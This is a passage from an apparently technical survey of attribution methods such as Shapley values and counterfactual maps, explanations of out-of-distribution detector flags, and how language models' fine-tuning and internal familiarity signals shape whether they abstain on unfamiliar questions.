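$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

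This is the average change in output when feature $i$ becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. With two features, it reduces to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

A classifier needs a complete input, so the method has to fill in the unknown features. For marginal Shapley values, the replacements come from random training examples, whatever the known features are, while for conditional Shapley values they come only from examples that match the known features.

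*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how much depends on this choice. The data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are equally common. One model computes $f = x_1$. The example extends by symmetry to a second model, $g = x_2$. The two models give the same output for every input in the data. The table shows how each method explains the output of 1 for the input (1, 1).

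| Model and method | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$, marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| $g = x_2$, marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0.5) |
| $f = x_1$, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $g = x_2$, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

For $f$, the methods differ in their entries for $v(\{2\})$. Given $x_2 = 1$, the conditional method uses only the example (1, 1), for which $f$ is 1. The marginal method also combines $x_2 = 1$ with $x_1 = 0$ from the other example. This produces the input (0, 1), which never occurs, and lowers the average to 0.5.

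More generally, take any model that outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). If it outputs $a$ for (1, 0) and $b$ for (0, 1), its marginal values at (1, 1) are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 - a + b}{4}.$$

Any departure from an even split comes from $a$ and $b$, which are the model's outputs on inputs that never occur.

### The dispute over which values are right

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values by treating the model's inputs as causes of its output and asking what would happen if someone set one input by hand and left the others alone. The others would keep their usual distribution, which is what the marginal method assumes. Their argument requires no knowledge of how pointed ears and whiskers are related in real cats, because the only causal fact it uses is that the model computes its output from its inputs. On this view, the conditional result for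 $f$ is wrong because it gives half the credit to a feature that $f$ never uses.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, disagree. They see it as a merit of conditional values that two models get identical explanations if they behave identically on the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie. In one experiment, they trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases, but the marginal value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar.

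The marginal value of zero may correctly describe the calculation here, because the adjusted network could have stopped using the entry for sex and picked up the same information from other entries. But it would badly mislead a regulator who wants to know whether predictions depend on people's sex.

Frye and colleagues also tested explanations of outliers. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features were near 0 or all were near 1. In an outlier, the first five features were near one of these values and the rest were near the other. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should give the first five features the five largest values. Marginal explanations failed this test about a quarter of the time with minimal noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise, while conditional ones failed far less often.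 Marginal explanations combine features from different points, which produced mixtures of zeros and ones that also looked like outliers. A defender of marginal values could reply that the correct answer in this test is based on how the data were generated, not on how the detector works.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, treats marginal and conditional values as answers to different questions. Marginal values describe how the prediction would change if someone set a feature to another value, which is useful for finding faults in a model. Conditional values describe how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. This distinction seems right, but it doesn't remove the problem with unrealistic inputs.

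In *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) prefers marginal values but shows how arbitrary they can be. His model predicts a quantity from a normally distributed number $x_1$ and a switch $x_2$, which is on exactly when $x_1$ is positive. Suppose the prediction follows a line through zero with a slope of 1 when $x_1$ is negative and 5 when it is positive. At $x_1 = -3$, the prediction is −3. If the model is a formula that extends both lines to impossible combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, his equations give the switch a value of about 2.2. If it is a decision tree whose predictions are flat there, the value is about −1.7. The two models agree wherever there are data, but the sign of the switch's value depends on which one the engineers fit.

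Two of the three people who argued for marginal values in 2019 later moved to a middle position. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) criticise marginal values for depending on model behaviour that may not matter in practice, and conditional values for depending too much on the distribution of the data. Their method still intervenes on features but uses the model's outputs only on the data manifold.

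The dispute looks different when the input being explained is unfamiliar. Suppose $x_1$ is pointed ears and $x_2$ is whiskers, which always occur together in the training photographs. A sketch shows the ears without the whiskers, so its input is (1, 0). The model $f$ outputs 1 and $g$ outputs 0. Marginal values at (1, 1) revealed this difference in advance, which conditional values could not. For $f$ at (1, 0), the marginal values are (0.5, 0) and the conditional values are (0.75, −0.25). The negative value attributes a lower output to the missing whiskers, even though the output doesn't depend on them.

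With a third feature, the conditional method can fail altogether, because at some point it has to fill in that feature from examples that have ears but no whiskers, and the data contain none. Software that estimates the conditional distribution would probably still return a number, but it would also be an extrapolation.

There is a fair case for using marginal values on unfamiliar inputs, as long as users remember how they are computed. A real network takes thousands of pixels as input, and the method averages over many spliced pictures, most of which look nothing like a sketch or an airplane. The values may therefore reflect how the network handles spliced pictures more than how it handles the pictures a user would show it.

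In practice, convenience strongly influences the choice between marginal and conditional values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal values, and that conditional ones require estimating a distribution for arbitrary combinations of known features. Choosing by clarity wouldn't lead to the safer option either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every missing feature independently, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

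### Making the altered inputs more familiar

For images, one remedy is to replace the hidden region with something plausible. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses an image generator that fills in a region to match its surroundings. The method searches for the smallest region that keeps the classifier confident in its label when the generator fills in everything else. The paper compares the generator with blurring, random colours and a flat average colour.

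On 1,971 ImageNet pictures, maps made with the best generator had the smallest share of their highlighted area outside a box drawn around the object. In a second test, on 1,533 pictures, the method had to replace fewer pixels to lower the classifier's score by a given amount. That test used the same generator for its replacements, which may have favoured the method, but weaker generators also beat the simple fillings. The first test counts any highlighted background as an error, even though an accurate map should highlight the water if the classifier recognises ducks by it.

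In 2018, the method took about a minute per picture on one graphics processor. A bigger problem for unfamiliar inputs is that the generator was trained on familiar pictures. A generator trained on pets might fill a gap in an airplane's fuselage with fur, and the classifier would then label a picture at least as strange as the original.

Hase and colleagues instead changed the classifier by adding a masked copy of every text to its training data, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of the words left. Masked inputs are then familiar, and the classifier learns which labels are likely given the remaining words. This moves its explanations closer to conditional Shapley values, because both depend on what can be inferred about the missing words from the remaining ones.

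Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and on masked inputs it rose by up to 22.9 points. Filling in plausible words with a language model did not work nearly as well. For ordinary networks, it often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best simple masking method, so the success of generators with images doesn't automatically carry over to text.

Results from the retrained networks also cast doubt on how researchers score explanations. In a standard test, researchers remove the words that an explanation marks as important and measure how far the network's confidence falls. Explanations for the retrained networks often did worse on such tests, in one comparison by 24 points. Hase and colleagues think explanations for the ordinary networks scored better because masked text is unfamiliar to those networks, which makes it easier to find a subset of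 words that pushes their confidence to an extreme. They advise against preferring an ordinary network on the grounds that it is easier to explain.

Training on masked inputs makes masks familiar to the classifier, but it doesn't make drawings or airplanes familiar. It also has to happen before anyone uses the classifier, so it can't repair explanations of a network already in use.

### Allowing only familiar inputs

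A stricter remedy is to ignore altered inputs that an out-of-distribution detector flags. Suppose a decision tree distinguishes pictures of the digits 0 and 1, and the detector is a neural network that decides which altered pictures count as familiar. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that, under mild conditions, computing an explanation of the tree's decision with this restriction is at least as hard as computing one for the detector.

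The increase can be large. Finding the smallest set of features that could change a tree's label normally takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. With a neural network as the detector, the task becomes NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. If the classifier is already a neural network, the restriction doesn't move the task into a harder class, because it was already that hard. These are worst-case results, and Amir and colleagues suggest that approximations might be easier to compute.

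Restricting explanations to familiar pictures stops working when the input is unfamiliar. One form of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of pixels that guarantees the label whatever the other pixels are. The restricted version requires only that every familiar picture containing those pixels gets the label. If no familiar picture contains the pixels of an airplane's wing, the wing meets this requirement trivially, so it counts as a sufficient reason for "dog" and equally for "cat".

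### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly confirms that the problem persists. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested methods that explain a label by selecting a small set of image patches. It used paired collections of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and existing methods did poorly on the unfamiliar ones. The paper proposes adding a measure of uncertainty, which it gets by slightly varying the network's weights.

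*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) cites research by Nieradzik and colleagues on deletion tests for images. They found that carelessly removing pixels created unfamiliar inputs and distorted the ranking of attribution methods. A method can therefore rank highest because of how a network reacts to missing pixels.

Some newer methods produce altered inputs that are closer to real data. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports a much smaller statistical distance between altered and original sequences for its own method than for conventional masking. This is progress on one cause of the problem, but a realistic-looking altered sequence can still lead to a wrong account of what the model used.

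Methods that look inside the network face a similar difficulty. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break a network's internal activity into a dictionary of directions that people can try to interpret. The dictionary is learned from examples, so it may fit poorly when unfamiliar inputs change the activity. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that the link between such changes and the accuracy of the explanations is unexplored, and proposes adapting part of the dictionary to the new data without changing the network.

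### What an attribution can say about an airplane

When the classifier labels an airplane "dog", a sound attribution can support a statement such as "replacing the airplane's nose with grey would lower the 'dog' logit by 2". This is a fact about the classifier and holds however unfamiliar the picture is. Such a statement always compares the picture with an altered version, here one with a grey patch, and a different replacement could give a different number.

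The statement doesn't make the airplane's nose a good reason for the label. Hase and colleagues warn that attributions don't justify a decision, because a model may have learned something that isn't worth acting on. If the map highlights a muzzle in a familiar photograph, and the classifier usually labels such photographs correctly, a user can reasonably think the muzzle was good evidence. That inference relies on the classifier's record with similar inputs, and the classifier has no such record for airplanes.

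If the map for a drawing of a cat highlights the pointed ears, it shows only that the ears raised the score. Most people would call the ears a good reason, and they would probably be right, but they would be relying on their own experience that drawn ears indicate a cat.

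## Explaining why an input was flagged as unfamiliar

A reviewer who sees a detector's flag knows only that the input's novelty score passed a threshold, not why. The reviewer should reject the classifier's label if the picture shows an airplane, ask for a new photograph if the camera lens was dirty, and keep the label if the detector was wrong about an ordinary cat. An attribution for the label is little help, because it explains the classifier's output and not the detector's score. Several research groups have tried to explain the flag itself.

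### Concepts that reproduce a detector's verdicts

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, look for a set of visual concepts that accounts for a detector's decisions. They start with a trained classifier, its detector, the training pictures and a collection of unlabelled pictures from elsewhere. A concept is a direction in one of the classifier's layers, which produces a vector for each patch of a picture. The concept's score for a patch is the inner product of the patch's vector with the concept's direction. Its score for the whole picture is the largest patch score, ignoring sign.

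To test whether a set of concepts is sufficient, Choi and colleagues keep only the concept scores and train a small network to rebuild the layer's activity from them. They then run the rest of the classifier and the detector on the rebuilt activity. If the concepts include what the detector depends on, it should separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures about as well as before. Detection completeness measures how much of that ability survives:

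$$\eta = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{rebuilt}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}.$$

If the AUROC falls from 90% to 81%, for example, the completeness is 0.31/0.40, or about 0.78.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a classifier for 50 kinds of animal, using photographs of scenes as the unfamiliar pictures. Concepts from an earlier method by Yeh and colleagues, which is based only on the classifier, preserved nearly all of the classifier's accuracy (0.977 on a similar scale). But their detection completeness was only 0.774 for MSP and 0.671 for the energy score. Choi and colleagues added training terms that preserve the detector's score on each picture and make accepted and flagged pictures differ in their concept scores. This raised detection completeness to 0.960 and 0.943 without reducing the classifier's accuracy.

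Concepts that explain the label do not necessarily explain why the input was flagged as unfamiliar, because a layer rebuilt from those concepts can give the right label with the wrong confidence.

The reviewer sees the explanation as a bar chart comparing the picture's concept scores with the average scores for familiar pictures that have the same predicted label and that the detector correctly accepted. Shapley values, calculated from detection completeness, identify the most important concepts for each label. For pictures labelled "collie", the top two were directions that Choi and colleagues named "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face" after looking at images illustrating them.

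Two of their examples show how the chart can help with diagnosis. In one, the energy detector accepted a scene photograph labelled "collie" because its score for furry dog skin was as high as a real collie's, and the photograph did contain such fur. Choi and colleagues consider this an understandable mistake. In the other, the detector flagged a horse, although horses were one of the 50 known classes. The classifier had labelled it "collie", but its concept scores did not fit the collie profile. They did not fit the horse profile either, because its important concepts were a round brown body and a brown oval face. Engineers could respond by adding horses of other colours to the training set. Choi and colleagues found that classifier errors like this one were the most common cause of detector failures.

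The chart is less helpful when a concept is missing. An airplane would probably score low on fur, but so might a badly blurred cat. No concept can represent wings if the network has no feature for them. A faithful explanation of an MSP decision describes the network's uncertainty between known labels, and Li and colleagues showed that this uncertainty can differ from novelty.

### Distance to the other classes

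Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use counterfactuals both to flag an input and to explain the flag. They look for the counterfactuals in feature space, which is faster than changing pixels. For each label $y$ other than the predicted label $\hat y$, the method finds a feature vector $c_y$ that the classifier would label $y$. The score is

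$$s_{\text{CF}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y \neq \hat y} \frac{\lVert c_y - \phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert \phi(x) - \mu\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature vector of the training set. Suppose a classifier has three labels, the counterfactuals for the two rival labels lie at distances of 2 and 4, and the input lies 10 from the average. The score is then $(0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3$. Unlike a novelty score, it is meant to be lower for unfamiliar inputs.

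In the simpler version of the method, $c_y$ is the nearest training example from class $y$. The other version uses an algorithm called NICE to replace only some of the input's features with that example's, which gives a counterfactual closer to the input. The table compares the better version on each dataset with the best of eight existing detectors. Stoica and colleagues tested only the simpler version on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

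| Familiar pictures | FPR95, counterfactual distance | FPR95, best existing detector | AUROC, counterfactual distance | AUROC, best existing detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25.80% | 23.81% | 93.50% | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.79% | 50.45% | 97.05% | 82.90% |
| ImageNet-200 | 33.55% | 35.01% | 92.55% | 90.21% |

On CIFAR-10, three existing detectors had a lower FPR95 than counterfactual distance. Liu and Qin's method, which quickly approximates the distance to the boundaries between classes, had the lowest. Counterfactual distance missed far fewer pictures of house numbers than their method did (5.69% against 22.50%) but far more photographs of scenes (48.57% against 29.16%).

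Counterfactual distance leads on ImageNet-200 only because of one collection, OpenImage-O, where its FPR95 was 1.55%. Over the other three collections, it averaged about 44%, against about 38% for Liu and Qin's method. On CIFAR-100, it beat every existing detector on every collection. The margins were so large that an independent replication would be valuable. Stoica and colleagues suggest it did well there because it measures distances to more boundaries. But when they used just the 25 most probable labels, the FPR95 rose only to 14.93%, so most of the boundaries seem to have added little.

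The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie closer to decision boundaries than familiar ones, which is false for an unfamiliar input that the classifier labels with high confidence. In feature space, the exact distance from an input to the boundary between "dog" and "cat" is

$$\frac{|z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}}|}{\lVert w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}\rVert}.$$

The denominator is the same for every input, so with two labels this distance ranks inputs in the same order as confidence does. An airplane photograph labelled "dog" with 97% confidence is as far from the boundary as a pet photograph with 97% confidence. Dividing by the distance from the training average might still separate them, but isn't guaranteed to. Nor is using training examples as counterfactuals, since the nearest example of another class only gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary.

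To explain a flag, the method shows the reviewer the training pictures nearest to the input in feature space. One row contains examples of the predicted class, and the others contain examples of rival classes, with their distances. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which the network labelled "3". The nearest 3s looked quite different from the 8 and were farther from it in feature space than the nearest 2s. A reviewer who sees that the input resembles none of the retrieved digits can conclude that it belongs to a new class.

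They also show an oddly written 5 that the network had labelled "0". The nearest examples overall were 5s that looked like the input, so a reviewer could recover the correct label. The two cases call for different responses, and the rows of examples show the difference, which a score would not. However, this depends on the reviewer recognising the digit. Making the same kind of judgement about a medical scan would be harder, especially for someone who needed the classifier's help.

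The explanation also reaches the reviewer only if the detector flags the input. When the unfamiliar inputs were the digits 6 to 9, the detector's FPR95 was 44.26%, meaning it accepted nearly half of them as familiar.

### How many pixels hold the label in place

Another approach uses the size of an explanation as the novelty score. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which explains a label by finding a set of pixels that is enough to guarantee it. If those pixels stay the same, small changes to all the others (up to 5% for handwritten digits) provably cannot alter the label.

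VeriX+ takes a network, a picture and this limit on the changes, and works as follows:

1. It estimates how much a small change to each pixel could lower the score of the predicted label, and ranks the pixels from least to most sensitive.
2. Starting with the least sensitive, it tries to release batches of pixels, so that they can vary along with those it has already released.
3. A verification program checks whether any allowed change to the released pixels could alter the label. If the program can't rule this out, VeriX+ splits the batch and tries the halves.
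4. The pixels that it cannot release form the explanation.

No pixel in the final set is removable on its own, although a different order might have led to a smaller set.

Wu and colleagues tested a network trained on handwritten digits with 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 pictures and 300 pictures of traffic signs. They first converted the colour pictures to grey and cropped them. Explanations were generally larger for the unfamiliar pictures. As a novelty score, explanation size had an AUROC of 93% for the CIFAR-10 pictures and 98% for the traffic signs, better than MSP both times. This is an easy test, because photographs look nothing like handwritten digits, and it doesn't show how well the score would detect a new digit.

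A large explanation doesn't show what caused the problem. On another digit network, explanations for familiar digits contained an average of 177 of the 784 pixels when the label was right and 399 when it was wrong. The size seems to reflect how easily small changes could alter the label, so it has the same weakness as distance to a boundary. If no allowed change to the picture can alter the label, the explanation contains no pixels, so an airplane that the network very firmly labels "dog" could look familiar by this measure.

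The pixels VeriX+ identifies explain the classifier's label, not why the input was flagged as unfamiliar. Finding them is also slow, taking an average of 42 seconds per picture for a small digit-recognition network and about six minutes for a CIFAR-10 network on a desktop workstation.

### Heat maps of what looks new

A map of the unfamiliar parts of a picture seems the most direct explanation. It might highlight an airplane's wings, or the whole picture if the camera had failed. Deciding what the map should show is difficult because nobody has labelled the unfamiliar pixels.

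In *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hornauer and Belagiannis train a second network, the decoder, to produce a map from a fixed classifier's features and predicted label. They create the target maps themselves. For each unfamiliar picture in a collection, they find the training picture with the closest features in the class the classifier predicts, rescale the pixel values of both pictures, and subtract one from the other. For familiar pictures, the target is zero everywhere. The novelty score is the average strength of the decoder's map over all pixels.

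For a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an FPR95 of 15.4%, compared with 36.5% for the best of five existing detectors. The corresponding figures were 52.7% and 67.8% on CIFAR-100, and 54.7% and 61.1% on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the decoder was trained on thousands of unfamiliar pictures and most of the other detectors use none.

The maps are harder to assess than the scores. Two photographs of the same dog can differ at almost every pixel if the dog moves slightly, so the target maps mark differences in position and background as well as new content. In the published examples of unfamiliar landscapes and textures, the highlighted regions spread across the entire picture.

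Hornauer and Belagiannis also simulated a faulty camera by changing the brightness and contrast of a photograph of a horse. The map for the original photograph was empty. When they multiplied the brightness by 2.5, the map highlighted most of the picture as unfamiliar, but not the horse's head. Cutting the contrast to a tenth also produced large highlighted regions. The method can respond to a camera fault, but a reviewer might struggle to tell the resulting map from that of an unfamiliar landscape.

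Many other novelty maps use an autoencoder, which, like Pomerleau's network, reconstructs its input from a much shorter code. The map usually shows the squared error at each pixel, on the assumption that the badly reconstructed pixels are the novel ones.

In *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization*, Feeney and Hughes (2021) tested this assumption with an autoencoder trained on the digits 0 to 4. For each test digit, they compared the error map with a saliency map, which shows how strongly a small change to each input pixel would affect the total error. The two maps can differ because the autoencoder compresses the whole image into one code, so an odd stroke in one place can worsen the reconstruction elsewhere.

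Feeney and Hughes compared the ten strongest pixels in each image's error map with the ten strongest in its saliency map. More than half of them matched in only 19% of the familiar digits and 8% of the new digits, 5 to 9. Near misses don't explain this result, because in the new digits the salient pixel with the worst match was on average about nine pixels from the nearest top pixel in the error map, and the images are only 28 pixels wide. Feeney and Hughes conclude that error maps are not enough to locate novelty.

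That conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but the experiment does not show which pixels were novel. A saliency map measures each pixel's influence on the error, and an influential pixel can be ordinary. Feeney and Hughes leave open whether saliency maps would be a suitable replacement. It isn't clear which pixels of an 8 should count as novel, since its novelty comes from how the two loops fit together.

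### Showing what the model could and could not reconstruct

In *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, Lee and Wagstaff (2019) give the viewer two pictures instead of a map. Their method, DEMUD-VIS, searches a large collection for "novel" images, meaning those that differ from the ones it has already selected. It therefore helps people explore a collection and does not monitor a classifier.

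The method represents each image by a feature vector $v$ from a network trained on ImageNet. It summarises the earlier selections by their average $\mu$ and their main directions of variation, the columns of a matrix $U$. It then splits each remaining image's features into

$$\hat v = UU^\top(v-\mu)+\mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = v - \hat v.$$

The vector $\hat v$ is the part of an image's feature vector that earlier selections can account for, and the residual $r$ is the rest. DEMUD-VIS selects the image with the longest residual, adds it to the model and repeats. A second network turns $\hat v$ and $r$ back into pictures.

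In one example, the method selected a picture of a yellow daisy when its earlier images included lemons but no similar flowers. The reconstruction looked like a pile of lemons, while the residual showed the flower's dark centre and petal texture, with little yellow. In pictures from a Mars rover, the method selected the same sensor twice, once clean and once after 772 Martian days of dust. For the dusty sensor, the reconstruction showed a clean one and the residual emphasised the dirt, so a reviewer could see that a known object had changed.

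Lee and Wagstaff found new classes fastest with features from the network's last layer before softmax, but the pictures made from those features were blurred or deformed. Features from two layers earlier gave readable pictures but slowed discovery. Measured as a percentage of perfect performance, discovery fell from 93% to 90% on a collection of yellow objects and from 95% to 68% on microscope pictures of stonefly larvae.

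### Tests on people

Researchers have illustrated most of these explanations with examples but have not tested them on reviewers. Stoica and colleagues claim that showing neighbouring examples reduces over-reliance on the classifier, but their evidence is the two digits, and they acknowledge the need for user studies. Hornauer and Belagiannis measured detection performance and displayed sample maps. Wu and colleagues say future work should examine whether their explanations are useful to people.

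Choi and colleagues did not run a study either, and they argue that a good one would be hard to design. People can compare an explanation of the label "collie" with their own guess about which concepts should matter. But to judge a detector, they would need a sense of the whole range of familiar pictures, which a few examples may not give them.

Lee and Wagstaff tested DEMUD-VIS on people. They showed volunteers the first 20 images it selected from the yellow collection, which contained ten classes such as lemons, corn and school buses. Participants said whether each image, compared with those they had already seen, showed a new type of object, a new aspect of a known type, or only unimportant new details or nothing new. They could also answer that they were not sure. Lee and Wagstaff randomly assigned people to see the images alone or with the reconstruction and residual, labelled "known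 content" and "new content". They analysed 280 complete responses, 159 without explanations and 121 with them.

The researchers had expected explanations to make people more confident, but "not sure" answers rose from 0.3% to 1.2%. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people reported a new type of object overall, but did change which images people chose.

With explanations, participants were more likely to report a new type of object for three images from classes they had already seen: corn with a green can, a daisy with a yellow centre, and bananas that were mostly stem and very green. They were less likely to do so for three images that did introduce a new class. Lee and Wagstaff interpret the first result as greater awareness of novelty within a class, which is fair, but "a new aspect of a known type" would have been a better answer for the daisy and the bananas. Judged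 by the class labels, the explanations made answers less accurate for all six images, though the can was arguably a new type of object.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because testing 20 images at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. Dropout may also have affected the comparison. Only 61% of people who started the survey with explanations finished it, compared with 80% of the others, and those who finished it tended to have more education. Participants didn't have to tell a new object from a camera fault or a detector error, so the study doesn't show whether such pictures would help a reviewer decide what to do about a flag.

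The three new classes that people became less likely to recognise were the second, third and fifth images in the survey, while the three images where explanations helped were the 14th, 16th and 17th. Lee and Wagstaff suspect that participants found the explanations confusing at first and then learned to use them. Everyone saw the images in the same order, and new classes mostly came early, so the study can't separate the effect of learning from that of the kind of novelty. They recommend training people more beforehand or letting them look back at the tutorial while they work.

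## How language models respond to unfamiliar questions

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary with the same softmax step that a classifier uses to choose a label. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small models that Kazei (2026) examines in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. These include the tokens for "I don't know", so a language model, unlike an ordinary classifier, can abstain without an added detector. Research since 2024 suggests that whether it abstains depends partly on its fine-tuning and partly on internal signals of how familiar the question is.

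### What counts as unfamiliar

The engineers behind the cat-dog classifier can check their photographs to confirm that none shows an airplane, but nobody can easily do the same for a model trained on a large part of the web. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, points out that the training text is so large that it is hard to define what is missing from it. *LUNA* (2023) adds that outsiders often cannot access the text. Researchers therefore use indirect measures of unfamiliarity, which capture different things.

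Developers usually disclose when a model's training data end, so researchers can instead collect text published after that cutoff. *LUNA* warns that such collections soon go out of date as new models appear. Kazei points out that if the easy questions are about events before the cutoff and the hard ones are about events after it, a test that seems to detect ignorance may only detect the year in the question. He added 153 obscure questions about older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of them wrong and never declined to answer. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all of those questions name a year.

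Popularity is another substitute. For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) collected the names of 1,200 Polish people and cities with widely varying numbers of Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented names. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a name appears in the training text.

Researchers can also question the model and call a subject unfamiliar if the model answers wrongly. This tailors the definition to the model being studied, but it defines unfamiliarity by wrong answers, and a model can also answer wrongly about a familiar subject.

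To be more certain that an input is unfamiliar to a model, researchers have to control the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on simple stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and then tests it on stories with errors added. The errors are almost certainly new to the model, but a misspelled word is a much simpler kind of novelty than an obscure question.

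### Fine-tuning and the fallback answer

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a broad collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show how it should respond. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the responses in the fine-tuning examples that were unfamiliar to it. Kang had earlier found that, on unfamiliar inputs, ordinary networks drift towards a constant answer that reflects their whole training set.

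The reasoning is that pretraining has already linked a familiar question to its answer, so fine-tuning can build on that link. When there is no link, the easiest way to reduce the training loss is to learn what answers to such questions usually look like. Let $U$ be the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and $s_i$ the target response for example $i$. The best guess that ignores the question is

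$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(P, s_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. With the usual loss, this is simply the mix of responses in $U$.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions whose answers were A, B, C or D. They scored how unfamiliar each question was by giving the pretrained model a few worked examples and measuring how little probability it assigned to the correct answer. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model. The training answers for the first copy were spread evenly over the four letters. The training answers for the second were spread evenly for familiar questions but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones.

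Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the copy with evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each letter, and the other moved towards 50% each for B and C. The copies differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so this is strong evidence that those examples caused the difference.

An experiment with short-answer trivia tested whether it matters which fine-tuning questions are answered "I don't know." A copy of the model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A copy trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often as familiarity fell. Another copy was trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, but these were assigned to questions regardless of familiarity. It gave that response at the same rate however familiar the test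 question was.

Rewards had a similar effect. When a correct answer earned 2 points and both a wrong answer and abstaining lost 3, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. A random guess among four letters averaged $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points, which is better than the $-3$ for abstaining. When abstaining had no penalty, the model increasingly abstained.

For longer texts, developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores responses during training. It can make the same kind of mistake, giving unfamiliar claims high scores if the unfamiliar examples in its training data had high scores. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on responses from the same pretrained model, which were mostly false when the subject was unfamiliar. With this method, 64% of the statements in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% with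 an ordinary reward model and 47% with no reward training. For plot summaries, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

These experiments used models fine-tuned for one task at a time, and Kang and colleagues note that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. They also don't show how the network distinguishes unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. It must do so somehow, because the model trained to say "I don't know" gave that answer to the right questions.

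### Signals that a name is known

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

They then examined the directions that sparse autoencoders had found in the network's activity, looking at the last token of each name. For each direction $j$, they calculated

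$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names that activate it. They did this separately for the four kinds of name and chose the direction whose lowest score was highest, so that it had to work for all four. It responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men". A direction chosen the opposite way responded to Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men".

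So far this is a correlation, which the network might make no use of. To test for an effect on behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the network by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $d$ to its activity $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d.$$

On 100 questions about unknown names, steering with the unknown-name direction raised the refusal rate of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to almost 100%. Steering with the known-name direction lowered it slightly, and in one case made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Preventing the model from writing to the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

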